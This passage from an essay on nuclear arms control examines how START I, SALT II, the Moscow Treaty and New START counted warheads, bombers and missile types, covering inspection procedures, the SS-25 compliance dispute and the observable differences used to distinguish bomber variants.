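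The argument also does not explain why the numbers were ten and eight. Each is exactly half the maximum the treaty allowed a bomber to carry, which looks more like a bargain than an estimate of military value. According to the commentary, the differences between the American and Soviet rules reflected each side's practices and compromises in the talks.

The discount also suited the United States, which had more to gain from a low count because its bomber force was much larger. In September 1990, START I's counting rules gave the United States 10,563 warheads, 8,210 of them on ballistic missiles, which leaves 2,353 for its bombers. The same subtraction leaves 855 for Soviet bombers. The Soviet Union complained during the talks that the rule undercounted American cruise missiles, and the requirement to count aircraft beyond the first 150 by the number of missiles they were equipped to carry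 was partly a response.

The negotiators had a practical reason to attribute some number of warheads to bombers, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on board. The Arms Control Association made this point about New START, though it called that treaty's rule of one warhead per nuclear bomber "somewhat arbitrary". This explains why the negotiators had to assume a number, but not why they chose the number they did. Assuming 20 for the American bombers and 16 for the Soviet ones would have been just as easy to check.

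Critics object that such rules make a treaty's totals misleading. The commentary itself states that the number of bomber weapons actually deployed "almost certainly will be higher" than the attributed number. It puts START I's reductions in attributed warheads at 43 percent for the United States and 42 percent for the Soviet Union, but states that no single percentage describes the cuts accurately. Anyone who took 6,000 as the size of each side's deployed force would be wrong by an amount that depended on that side's mix of bombers and missiles.

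The objection is correct about the totals, but it does not show that the rule failed. Both governments knew about the discount when they signed, and they also knew the greatest possible undercount for cruise missiles, because the treaty capped the number on each bomber. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* later criticised New START for dropping those caps of 16 to 20, which suggests that they were useful. Attributing one warhead to each bomber armed only with bombs set no such limit on the undercount.

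The problem is more serious when people compare totals across treaties. The 200 bombers in the invented force count as 1,100 warheads under START I. Under a rule of one warhead per bomber, they would count as 200, so the total would fall by 900 even if no weapons were removed.

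## From attributed numbers to actual counts

START I's attributed totals matched the real forces only if both sides kept their missiles nearly full and destroyed launchers they no longer used. By the 2000s, the United States had stopped doing either. *New START* (Pifer 2010) compares the attributed and real totals for July 2009, when the two governments last exchanged START I data. The treaty attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which had deployed about 2,200. Russia's attributed total was almost 3,900, while most analysts put its real total at 2,600 to 2,700.

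### Removing warheads under START I

START I allowed some downloading, which means removing warheads from a deployed missile. A state that followed the treaty's procedure could lower the number of warheads attributed to that missile. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had to remove a set number of reentry vehicles from every ICBM at a base, or from every submarine missile at the bases on a particular ocean, so it could not choose missiles one by one.

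The base-wide rule made inspection simple, because a single missile with too many reentry vehicles would prove a violation. The treaty also restricted downloading to a few existing missile types and capped the total reduction at 1,250 warheads, which limited how many warheads could quickly be put back.

For some missiles, the owner also had to replace the platform that holds the reentry vehicles. A missile that loses four warheads but keeps its old platform still has four empty places, which crews can refill from storage. If the new platform has fewer places, the owner must make and install another one to restore the old load, which takes longer and gives the other side more chance to notice.

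The United States removed more warheads than these rules allowed it to deduct, so the treaty continued to count warheads that were in storage.

### Empty silos that counted as full

START I also counted missiles that had been retired. It treated a silo as holding a missile until the owner destroyed the silo, either by digging it out to a depth of at least eight metres or by blowing it up to a depth of at least six. The United States retired the last of its 50 Peacekeeper ICBMs, which carried ten warheads each, in 2005, but the Air Force did not destroy their silos, so the treaty still counted the missiles as deployed.

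The State Department fact sheet *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) lists this among several anomalies. The United States had also converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles. Their 96 former launch tubes could no longer hold a ballistic missile, but each still counted as carrying eight warheads.

| Launchers | Warheads attributed to each | Warheads counted | Warheads present |
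|---|---|---|---|
| 50 empty Peacekeeper silos | 10 | 500 | 0 |
| 96 converted Trident tubes | 8 | 768 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,268 | 0 |

These launchers alone made up more than a fifth of the American total in 2009. The rule guarded against hidden missiles, but by then it mostly penalised the United States for not paying to demolish silos it had no plans to use.

### The Moscow Treaty's missing definition

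The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but did not define a deployed warhead or include a counting rule. The United States counted the warheads on its missiles and the bomber weapons stored at bomber bases. Russia counted no bomber weapons because it kept none on its aircraft. If each country had stored 500 bombs at its bomber bases, the United States would have counted all 500 and Russia none.

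Even under the American definition, the count could fall without any dismantling. The nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen reported in 2010 that the United States had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from its bomber bases to central storage over the previous five years. Those weapons no longer counted, although the Air Force could have returned them to the bases.

The treaty had no verification provisions, and the parties had to report their warhead numbers only once, on 31 December 2012. New START replaced it before then. Until START I expired in 2009, each side still learned a good deal about the other's launchers from START I's inspections and data exchanges, but neither side could use them to determine whether the other was meeting a limit that the two governments defined differently.

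### What New START counted

New START, signed in 2010, counted the reentry vehicles actually on deployed missiles. Two missiles of the same type could have different counts, and a country could change a missile's load while the treaty was in force. This suited the United States, whose navy put different numbers of warheads on different Trident missiles. Under attribution, every Trident would have counted as eight.

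START I made it easier to move to an actual count. Its inspectors had already looked at the front ends of missiles to confirm that none carried more reentry vehicles than the attributed number, and New START used much the same inspection to check for an exact number. The two governments also trusted each other more than in the 1980s, and the United States had spent 15 years learning how Russia operated its forces.

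The count no longer depended on flight tests, so telemetry mattered less. START I had required nearly all telemetry to be open. New START provided for exchanges on up to five tests a year, but in practice the parties exchanged data on only one a year.

Bombers were the exception to the actual count. Each deployed nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, whatever weapons it could carry.

New START also counted launchers separately from the missiles in them. A missile in a launcher counted towards the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Removing the missile lowered that total, but the empty launcher still counted towards the limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. For example, a Trident submarine in a long overhaul carried no missiles, so its tubes counted only towards the limit of 800. The higher limit was meant to restrict how many empty launchers a state could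 quickly fill.

The parties could store any number of missiles, but they had to keep them at declared places and could take no more than 30 days to move one between two such places. They also had to give notice whenever they put a missile into a launcher or took one out, and at least 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory.

Under New START, every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, usually the serial number from the factory. START I had required these only for mobile ICBMs. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* prohibited changing an identifier and required a copy on the missile's canister and on or near its launcher. If inspectors found a missile at a base where the database did not list it, they had evidence of a violation even if they did not know the other side's total number of missiles.

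### How an inspection worked

Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were at places such as storage and repair facilities. An inspection of a silo-based ICBM went roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors flew to an agreed point of entry, where their hosts examined their equipment. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base to inspect.
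2. Restrictions then applied to the containers, launch canisters and vehicles at the site, so that the hosts could not rearrange things before the team arrived.
3. At the base, the hosts gave the team the number of warheads on each deployed missile.
4. The inspectors chose one missile.
5. At the silo, they watched their escorts take a satellite navigation reading to confirm that it was the right one. The reading had to be within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres north to south.
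6. The inspectors could read the missile's identifier and compare it with the database.
7. The hosts prepared the front of the missile for viewing, and the inspectors counted the reentry vehicles.

The hosts had to state the number of warheads on every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose, so they risked discovery if they gave a false number for any of them.

In the last step, the hosts could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their exact shape and surface, because those details could help a foreign engineer understand the weapon. The covers still had to let the inspectors count the reentry vehicles, since the inspectors needed only their number for the treaty.

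Sometimes the front of a missile also held an object that the hosts said was not nuclear. They could prove it with a neutron detector, since nuclear warheads emit neutrons. The escorts measured the background radiation at least 50 metres from the missile while the inspectors watched. The average of their readings gave a comparison number:

comparison number = average background count + 4 × √(average background count), rounded up

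With an average background of 200 counts, the comparison number is 257. If the hosts moved the object away from the missile and the detector then averaged 257 or less, the team recorded the object as non-nuclear. Random counts usually vary by about the square root of their average, so a margin of four times the square root makes a harmless object very unlikely to fail. Readings from the warheads themselves could have revealed something about their design, and the procedure did not include them. The inspectors did not need them because every reentry vehicle counted towards the limit, even one with a conventional warhead.

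### How much a sample can show

The inspectors could look at only ten missiles a year, but random selection makes even a small sample useful. Suppose that a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts an extra warhead on some of them. If every missile is equally likely to be chosen, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

chance of detection = 1 − (share of missiles that are honest)^(number of inspections)

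| Missiles with an extra warhead | After 10 inspections | After 50 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 400 | 10 percent | 39 percent |
| 20 of 400 | 40 percent | 92 percent |
| 100 of 400 | 94 percent | Almost certain |

The system would probably miss a few extra warheads in the first year but would probably detect a hundred. Pifer wrote that verification should detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. By that standard, ten inspections a year looks adequate, provided the cheating state can't swap the warheads after the inspectors name the base.

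### Hidden bomber weapons

New START counts each bomber as one warhead, which Kristensen called a "fake" count. He calculated that the rule would leave out about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads if applied to the forces of early 2010. A Russian base with 36 bombers would count as 36 warheads even if its bunkers held hundreds.

He also argued, correctly, that the rule could allow more warheads than the Moscow Treaty had. Suppose a country has 60 nuclear bombers with 16 weapons available for each. The bombers count as 60 of the 1,550 warheads allowed, so the country can put 1,490 on its missiles. It then has 2,450 weapons available, 250 more than the Moscow Treaty's upper figure.

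Pifer gave the usual defence, that bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons. That is a good argument against counting the weapons on board, but the parties could have counted those in the bunkers instead. American officials cited by Kristensen said that the United States wanted to count the actual number of bomber weapons, but that Russia would not accept inspections of the bunkers.

The older American argument for discounting bombers because they are slow, which Pifer also mentioned, fits New START poorly. The treaty had no separate limit on missile warheads, so attributing few warheads to each bomber left room for more on missiles. At ten warheads per bomber, the same 60 aircraft would have used 600 of the 1,550 warheads allowed and left 950 for missiles instead of 1,490. The rule therefore allowed more of the fast weapons that the discount was meant to discourage.

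### Putting warheads back

An actual count also leaves out the empty places on a missile. The table below uses the force the United States planned in 2014, with 60 bombers to bring it to the limit of 700. The Trident figure in the middle column is what was left under the warhead limit. The last column assumes three warheads on each Minuteman III and eight on each Trident.

| Part of the force | Warheads at the treaty limit | Warheads with full missiles |
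|---|---|---|
| 400 Minuteman III missiles | 400 | 1,200 |
| 240 Trident missiles | 1,090 | 1,920 |
| 60 bombers, counted as one each | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 1,550 | 3,180 |

The United States could thus have doubled its counted total without building a missile. Pifer similarly estimated that it could increase its deployed warheads to perhaps more than 3,000 within months, and he regarded this as insurance against Russian cheating. Russia could add far fewer warheads because its missiles were already close to full. Kristensen thought the disparity was a problem and called for the United States to reduce its launchers and reserve warheads.

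Both were describing the same empty places on American missiles, which would naturally look less reassuring from Moscow. START I's attributed numbers had exaggerated how many warheads those missiles carried, but they were a reasonable measure of how many the missiles could carry. New START described the current force more accurately but was a worse guide to the force that might exist a year later. Its launcher limits still capped the growth, since a stored warhead is of little use without a missile or bomber to carry it.

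### Reloading the launchers

Critics also objected that New START did not limit non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers, whereas START I had allowed each side no more than 250. They worried that Russia could stockpile missiles and reload its mobile launchers after firing.

The Congressional Research Service considered this unlikely. Russian crews would have had to take spare missiles and loading equipment into the field and reload in the middle of a nuclear war, which they had never practised. Russia was also adding fewer than ten missiles a year to its force, so it had few to hide. The argument about reloading is persuasive. Production was that low in 2010, but nothing in the treaty required it to stay low for the next 15 years.

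Some critics, including Christopher Ford, also found a possible gap in the treaty's wording. It defined a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism together with the "self-propelled device" that carries it, and a railway wagon is not self-propelled. Others answered that the general definition of an ICBM launcher covered any device that could launch an ICBM. The negotiators had not written a separate definition for rail-mobile launchers because Russia had closed its last base for rail-mobile missiles in 2007. If Russia had deployed such missiles again, the treaty's consultative commission could have settled the matter.

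### What the parties lost after 2020

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The two governments still exchanged data and notices, but neither could open a randomly chosen missile to check the other's declarations. This damaged New START's warhead count more than it would have START I's. Under attribution, an analyst could count silos and submarines by satellite and multiply by the agreed number of warheads for each. An actual count depends on the owner's declaration, which satellites can't confirm.

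In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would stay within the numerical limits. The regular data and notices then stopped. Without them, the list of identifiers went out of date, and an unfamiliar missile at a base was no longer clear evidence of a violation.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, with the one extension it allowed already used. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the central limits while the two sides negotiated a new framework, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China.

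### Talks after the Shenzhen summit

Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

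The next day, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told reporters that there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or among all three countries (Коммерсантъ, *Рябков*, 2026). A week later, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov confirmed that the three governments had not scheduled separate consultations on nuclear risks, though their diplomats could agree on further steps themselves (Башинформ, *Ушаков*, 2026). In its December commentary, the Arms Control Association wrote that there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China.

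The United States and Russia still use some older measures to reduce the risk of war, including an agreement to notify each other before certain missile launches. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests extending such notices to include China, and considers a more ambitious voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each of the three countries. It cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it had. Countries could use satellites to check much of a limit on silos, submarines and bombers without New START's inspections, though mobile missiles would be harder to count. But, like SALT I, a limit on missiles and bombers alone would leave each country free to add warheads to the missiles it already had.

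## When a modified missile counts as a new type

Any rule that applies by type has to define where one type ends and the next begins. Engineers keep improving a missile after it enters service, and at some point the improved missile is no longer the one the parties agreed to limit or count.

SALT II and START I both defined when a modified missile counted as a new type, but they gave states opposite reasons to dispute the classification. SALT II restricted new types of ICBM, so a state could gain by describing a new missile as an improved old one. START I allowed new types but attributed a fixed number of warheads to each existing type, so a state that wanted to put more warheads on an old missile could gain by describing the improved version as new. If a small change is enough to make a missile a new type, the first claim is harder to make and the second is easier.

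### SALT II's 5 percent margin

The Carter administration first proposed banning all new types of ICBM, but the Soviet Union refused. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the two sides settled on one new missile each, which let the United States go ahead with the MX (later named Peacekeeper). The new missile had to be a light ICBM, and the limit did not cover submarine-launched missiles. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation, later called the restriction only "a gesture" towards the limits on missile quality that Washington had wanted.

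Under the agreed statements in The American Presidency Project text, an ICBM was new if it differed from those flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in any one of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 percent

The four measurements limited one another. A cylinder that is 5 percent longer and 5 percent wider has about 16 percent more volume, but the owner could not fill all the extra space with propellant, because that would raise the launch-weight by more than 5 percent.

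The margin applied to decreases as well as increases. Without an exception, removing warheads could have made a missile light enough to count as a prohibited new type. SALT II therefore allowed larger decreases in weight if they came from carrying fewer reentry vehicles or penetration aids. A state could also reduce the propellant, but only together with the payload.

The list left out some of the changes that matter most in war. A better guidance system could make a missile far more accurate without changing its size or weight, and the definition did not cover whether the missile was based in a silo or on a truck.

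### How light a single reentry vehicle could be

SALT II also restricted the reentry vehicles on missile types that already existed in May 1979. If a type carried several reentry vehicles, none could weigh less than the lightest one its owner had tested on that type by then. If a missile carried only one reentry vehicle and had a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half the missile's throw-weight.

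According to President Reagan's compliance report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984), the half-weight rule was meant to stop states from quickly converting single-warhead missiles to MIRVs. If a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms has a reentry vehicle that weighs 300 kilograms, it could carry three of them and have 100 kilograms left for the equipment that releases and aims them. If the reentry vehicle weighs 500 kilograms, two of them would leave nothing for that equipment.

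START I's 40 percent rule addressed a similar danger by increasing the number of warheads counted for a missile, whereas SALT II banned the missile. SALT II's half-weight rule did not apply to the one new type the treaty allowed each side, so a missile's classification determined which restrictions it faced.

### The SS-25

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with several warheads, and told the United States that this was its one new type. In February 1983 it began testing the SS-25, a smaller missile with a single warhead. The Soviet Union said the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s.

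The claim had some initial plausibility, since the State Department itself listed the SS-13 among earlier Soviet solid-fuel missiles of similar size to the SS-25. The department objected to the SS-25's throw-weight, which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put at 50 percent more than the SS-13's, ten times the margin SALT II allowed. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied in June 1986 that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's.

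The American estimates would have needed large errors for Akhromeyev to be right. On a scale where the estimate for the SS-13 is 100, the estimate for the SS-25 is 150. If both were wrong by the same percentage, in the directions he described, each would have to be off by about 18 percent. The true figures would then be about 118 and 124, a difference of 5 percent. If only one estimate were wrong, its error would have to be larger.

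The treaty documents gave no figures that could settle the argument. The data the two governments exchanged with SALT II listed numbers of launchers and bombers but no missile weights or dimensions. The Soviet Union would not disclose the specifications of either missile, so the United States had to calculate them from observed flights and intercepted telemetry.

At first, in a January 1984 report, the American government called the SS-25 only a "probable violation" of the limit on new types and described the evidence as "somewhat ambiguous". It was more definite about the half-weight rule. The Soviet Union argued that the SS-25 was an existing type, in which case its reentry vehicle had to make up half the throw-weight. The report concluded that it did not. A secret presidential directive from the same month, also in the Reagan Library, shows that this conclusion rested on a single test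 in 1983, the only one for which the United States had the data.

The half-weight argument had the advantage of not depending on the old SS-13. One flight was also enough to break the rule, because it prohibited testing such a missile as well as deploying it. But a single flight gave analysts little chance to check their measurement, and both American arguments used the same estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight. Suppose the estimate was 1,000 kilograms and the reentry vehicle weighed 450 kilograms, or 45 percent of the estimated throw-weight. If the true throw-weight was 900 kilograms, the reentry vehicle made up exactly half and the test was legal. An overestimate of the kind Akhromeyev alleged would therefore have weakened both arguments.

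In a February 1985 letter to Congress (Reagan Library, 1985), Reagan listed as a violation what the administration had previously called a probable breach of the new-type limit. *NSDD 161* (Federation of American Scientists), a directive from the same month, bases this judgement on "convincing evidence" from two years of Soviet tests.

In October 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed that the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-25 and called this an "unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*. The Soviet Foreign Ministry denied the violation, the newspaper reported in *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*. By June 1986 Weinberger counted 72 deployed SS-25s.

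The Soviet Union also pointed out that the United States was planning two new missiles, the MX and the small, single-warhead Midgetman. American officials answered that the Midgetman was still far from its first flight test (Time, *A report on arms infractions*). They were right under the text of SALT II, which prohibited testing and deploying a second new type but not designing one. If the United States had tested the Midgetman while the limit applied, it would have been in the same position as the Soviet Union.

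The SS-25's mobility did not affect whether it counted as a new type. Weinberger stressed that the missile was mobile, which made it harder for the United States to destroy in a war. Mobility was a major change from the SS-13, since all 1,398 ICBM launchers that the Soviet Union declared in 1979 were fixed. A separate protocol to SALT II banned the deployment of mobile ICBMs, but only until the end of 1981, more than a year before the SS-25 first flew.

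On the published evidence, the American position on throw-weight looks stronger than the Soviet one, because the Soviet defence required such large errors. But the American position was never proved, and the 1984 report did not include the weights behind its findings. The dispute still contributed to the end of SALT II's limits. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing them, and the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* gives Soviet non-compliance as his main reason, with the SS-25 as one of several examples.

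### Encrypted telemetry

American analysts relied heavily on telemetry to estimate the SS-25's throw-weight. A test missile usually transmitted on 40 to 60 channels, each carrying information about part of its performance. Soviet engineers had encoded some of these channels since the mid-1970s, which hid their contents from the Americans.

For several years, US negotiators could not mention telemetry to the Soviet delegation because what the United States could learn from intercepted signals was highly secret. Until a Soviet negotiator raised telemetry himself, they had to argue for limits on "deliberate concealment" without naming the kind that worried them most. They did not propose a complete ban on encryption because they thought the Soviet Union would refuse it.

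SALT II therefore banned only encryption that impeded verification, and American officials acknowledged that applying this rule was a "judgment call". The rule was also hard to enforce because, to show that an encrypted channel mattered, the United States would have had to reveal what it could calculate from that channel, and the Soviet Union could have used this information to hide more. The new-type definition made the problem worse, since analysts need fairly complete data to tell a 4 percent change in throw-weight from a 6 percent one.

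The Soviet Union reportedly increased its encryption sharply around 1981. Earle thought this was because the United States had made clear it would not ratify SALT II, though he called this his "subjective view". The encryption was most extensive on the SS-25, the missile whose classification depended most on the data. The Reagan administration declared the encryption a violation as well, but the Soviet Union said it had stayed within the rule.

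START I banned encryption of missile test signals, with limited exemptions, so a party that found encrypted signals outside those exemptions no longer had to show that it needed them for verification. New START later limited access to exchanges of data from a few tests a year.

### START I's tests for a new type

START I still compared physical characteristics but widened most of the margins. The comparison below uses the treaty's definitions as the Federation of American Scientists reproduces them.

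| Characteristic | Change that made an ICBM new under SALT II | Change that made a missile new under START I |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any | Any |
| Type of propellant in any stage | Any | Any |
| Launch-weight | More than 5 percent | 10 percent or more |
| Length | More than 5 percent, for the missile | 10 percent or more, for the missile without its front section or for the first stage |
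| Diameter | More than 5 percent, at the widest point | 5 percent or more, for the first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5 percent | An increase of 21 percent or more, together with a change of 5 percent or more in first-stage length |

Any one row was enough under either treaty. START I applied its tests separately to ICBMs and submarine missiles.

According to the US government's commentary, START I's negotiators chose wider margins so that a state would have to do substantial engineering work and flight testing before it could claim a new type, and so that inspectors could tell new types from old ones. SALT II needed narrow margins because it was meant to prevent new missiles, but under START I they would have let a state obtain a new warhead count for a slightly altered missile.

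To count as a new type, a missile had to differ from every type that either party had already declared, but not always in the same way. It could have more stages than one older type, a different propellant from another and a wider first stage than a third. If it matched any older type on every test, it counted as that type.

The negotiators also ruled out some easy ways to make a missile count as longer. They excluded the front section from the overall length, so a longer nose cone made no difference. For the first stage, they measured only the motor if it burned solid propellant, or the tanks added together if it burned liquid, so a state could not add an empty section between two stages and call the result a new type.

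### Why more throw-weight was not enough

A rocket can carry a heavier payload over a shorter range, so a state that had tested an old missile with a light payload could later test it with a heavier one. If a 21 percent increase in payload had been enough by itself to make a missile a new type, a state might have created a new type without changing the rocket.

START I reduced this risk by requiring the owner to demonstrate the new throw-weight to a specified range. The required change in the first stage tied the new payload to a physical change in the missile. Lengthening a stage by 5 percent at the same diameter gives it about 5 percent more room for propellant, and an inspector can measure the added length on the ground. This is probably why the negotiators paired the two tests. Only an increase in throw-weight counted, perhaps because any owner can make a missile's payload lighter.

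Both changes had to be measured against the same older type. The invented missiles below show why.

| Missile | Throw-weight | First-stage length |
|---|---|---|
| Existing type A | 1,000 kg | 8.00 m |
| Existing type B | 1,200 kg | 8.50 m |
| Proposed new type | 1,220 kg | 8.05 m |

The proposed missile has 22 percent more throw-weight than type A, but its first stage is less than 1 percent longer. Compared with type B, its first stage is about 5.3 percent shorter, but its throw-weight is less than 2 percent greater. The missile failed the test under START I because the owner could not combine the throw-weight comparison from type A with the length comparison from type B. Combining them would have allowed a missile that closely resembled both types to pass.

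The SS-25 would have been harder to classify under this test than under SALT II's. Even if its throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, that alone would not have made it a new type. The two governments would also have had to compare the first stages, or find a large enough difference in one of the other characteristics.

### When a state wants its missile to be new

START I counted each missile as carrying the number of warheads attributed to its type, and it prohibited the missile from carrying more. A state that wanted to put three warheads on a single-warhead missile therefore needed the modified missile to qualify as a new type, which would receive its own number.

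Reagan's February 1987 directive had already predicted that within three years the Soviet Union would test another version of the SS-25, one that "could have a MIRVed payload option". While SALT II's limit applied, the Soviet Union had an interest in arguing that each of its new missiles was close to an old one, but if it wanted a MIRVed SS-25 under START I, it would have had to argue that the missile was different enough to count as a new type.

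START I also did not count a missile as a new type merely because a state moved it to a different kind of launcher. An existing ICBM placed on a submarine met the treaty's definitions of both an ICBM and a submarine-launched missile, but it remained an existing type and kept its attributed number of warheads. The same rule applied to a submarine missile placed in a silo.

### Small changes and the baseline

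A margin also needs a starting point. Suppose that a state increases a missile's throw-weight by 4 percent, puts the new version into service, and later does the same again. After several changes:

total change = 1.04^(number of changes) − 1

| Version | Throw-weight | Change from the original | Change from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 kg | – | – |
| First modification | 1,040 kg | 4.0 percent | 4 percent |
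| Second modification | 1,082 kg | 8.2 percent | 4 percent |
| Third modification | 1,125 kg | 12.5 percent | 4 percent |
| Fourth modification | 1,170 kg | 17.0 percent | 4 percent |
| Fifth modification | 1,217 kg | 21.7 percent | 4 percent |

With a 5 percent margin and a fixed baseline, a missile whose throw-weight grows by 4 percent with each modification becomes a new type at the second modification. If each version is instead compared with the one before it, no version counts as a new type, even though the throw-weight has doubled after 18 modifications.

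SALT II used fixed baselines. It compared modified missiles of existing types with the versions that the two sides had flight-tested by 1 May 1979, so a state could not use up the 5 percent margin and then measure another 5 percent from the modified missile. Each side could also develop one new type, and the negotiators had to allow for changes to it during testing. The number of stages and the types of propellant could not change after the first launch, but the dimensions and weights could change until the 25th launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came first. After that, the 5 percent margin applied.

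The treaty also limited how much the design could change just before the baseline was set. No parameter could vary by more than 10 percent over the last 12 of those launches. A state could still gain by making the last test missile the heaviest. If the throw-weight rose from 1,000 to 1,100 kilograms during the 12 launches, the state could later deploy the missile with 1,155 kilograms, 15.5 percent more than the lightest of them had carried.

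START I compared a missile with each type that the parties had already declared. A modified missile that did not meet the criteria for a new type stayed in its old type, so in principle each modification in the table's series would be measured against the declared types rather than the previous modification. This was less certain for launch-weight, which START I took from the heaviest missile "of that type" in flight tests, so each heavier version could raise the baseline for the next. This reading would have been a serious loophole if the treaty had banned new types. It mattered less under START I because a missile that stayed in its old type also kept its old limit on warheads.

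A fixed baseline works only if both sides know what the original was like. The SS-25 dispute concerned a missile from the 1960s whose weight one side would not disclose and the other had to estimate. Comparing each version with its predecessor would have required less knowledge of old missiles, but it would have allowed unlimited gradual change. Anyone writing a rule for AI models, which developers also modify in small steps, would face the same choice. START I let the parties check the older missile as well as the new one. If a state claimed a new type because of a change in launch-weight, the other side could weigh both missiles or determine their weights by another agreed method. The two governments had to settle the procedures for this before deployment began.

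## Telling variants apart by observable differences

Counting by type includes some aircraft and missiles that lack the capability a treaty is meant to limit. A tanker can share its design with a heavy bomber, and if one B-52 carries long-range cruise missiles, the other B-52s count as cruise missile carriers too. SALT II and START I therefore did not count an item with the rest of its type if the other side could see differences showing that it belonged in another class.

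The two treaties used three standards for these differences.

| Standard | What the difference had to show | How the other side could see it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally related observable differences (SALT II) | Whether the aircraft could perform the controlled mission | National technical means | Soviet tankers of a heavy bomber type |
| Externally observable differences (SALT II) | Which group the item belonged to | From the outside | B-52s with and without cruise missiles |
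| "Distinguishable" (START I) | A functional difference, plus an external one if the functional one was hidden | National technical means, or inspection if those were inconclusive | Bombers of one type with different weapons |

### SALT II's two standards

The stricter SALT II standard, as reproduced in NTI's *SALT II* (1979), required an aircraft to have observable features that showed whether it could do the job of a heavy bomber, or that of a bomber carrying long-range cruise missiles. A painted number would not have been enough, because it does not affect what an aircraft can do.

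The weaker standard applied to the four bomber types the treaty named. A B-52 without cruise missiles only had to look different from the B-52s that carried them, even if it was capable of carrying them too. The negotiators probably accepted this because every B-52 counted as a heavy bomber anyway, so the difference decided only whether it also counted towards the limit of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles and cruise missile carriers. The stakes were higher for medium bombers, because if some aircraft of a type carried long-range cruise missiles, the whole type became heavy, and the others could escape the treaty's limits only by meeting the stricter standard.

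SALT II also relied on external features for cruise missiles. A missile that could not fly more than 600 kilometres did not count as long-range if it looked different from missiles that could. An unarmed drone did not count as a cruise missile if it looked different from one. Since it is hard to tell from a drone's appearance whether someone could fit it with a warhead, the treaty prohibited converting drones into long-range cruise missiles.

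### The tankers and the Tu-142

The 31 Soviet Myasishchev tankers, which NATO called Bisons, had to meet the stricter standard. Counting them as bombers would have added about a fifth to the 156 heavy bombers the Soviet Union declared in 1979. SALT II gave the Soviet Union six months from the treaty's entry into force to alter the tankers, but did not specify what it had to change. The treaty never entered into force, so the six-month period never began.

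American photo analysts were already following these aircraft. A top-secret report released by the CIA (1980), the fifth in a series on SALT-related activity, had separate sections on the Backfire, the Bison and the Bear, NATO's name for the Tupolev-95.

The Soviet Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tupolev-95, needed no visible change. The two sides agreed that "in their current configuration" these aircraft were a different type from the heavy bombers. The Soviet Union could keep improving them for hunting submarines, and the agreement set no precedent for other aircraft.

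Exempting an aircraft by name costs nothing and settles its status at signing, but it gives analysts no feature to look for afterwards. The Tu-142's exemption covered only its existing configuration, and the treaty did not define how much the Soviet Union could change the aircraft before the exemption lapsed. The tanker rule was more expensive for the owner but would have given the other side a feature to check in each photograph.

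START I also settled the status of the Bison partly by name. According to the text in Equipo Nizkor's *START I*, the treaty left out three Bisons that the Soviet Union had converted to carry oversized cargo. It counted all the others as "former heavy bombers", a class for tankers, reconnaissance aircraft and jamming aircraft without bombs or air-to-surface missiles.

### The B-52's wing-root fairings

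The United States marked its cruise missile carriers with strakelets, fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, discusses their cost. At the time, the Air Force planned to put cruise missiles on 105 B-52Gs and all 96 B-52Hs, and to leave 67 B-52Gs without them. It later equipped 98 B-52Gs, according to AirVectors, an aviation history site.

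Under the 1982 plan, the 201 carriers would have used 201 of the 1,320 places and left 1,119 for MIRVed missiles. If the other 67 B-52Gs had looked the same, they would have counted too, and the United States could have kept only 1,052 MIRVed missiles. (The figures leave out the older B-52Ds, which the Air Force was retiring.)

On the B-52G, the fairing also held larger air inlets that helped cool the aircraft's systems, including those that supported the cruise missiles. The B-52H did not need the extra cooling, yet the Air Force planned to spend $35 million on fairings for all 96 B-52Hs, or about $365,000 per aircraft.

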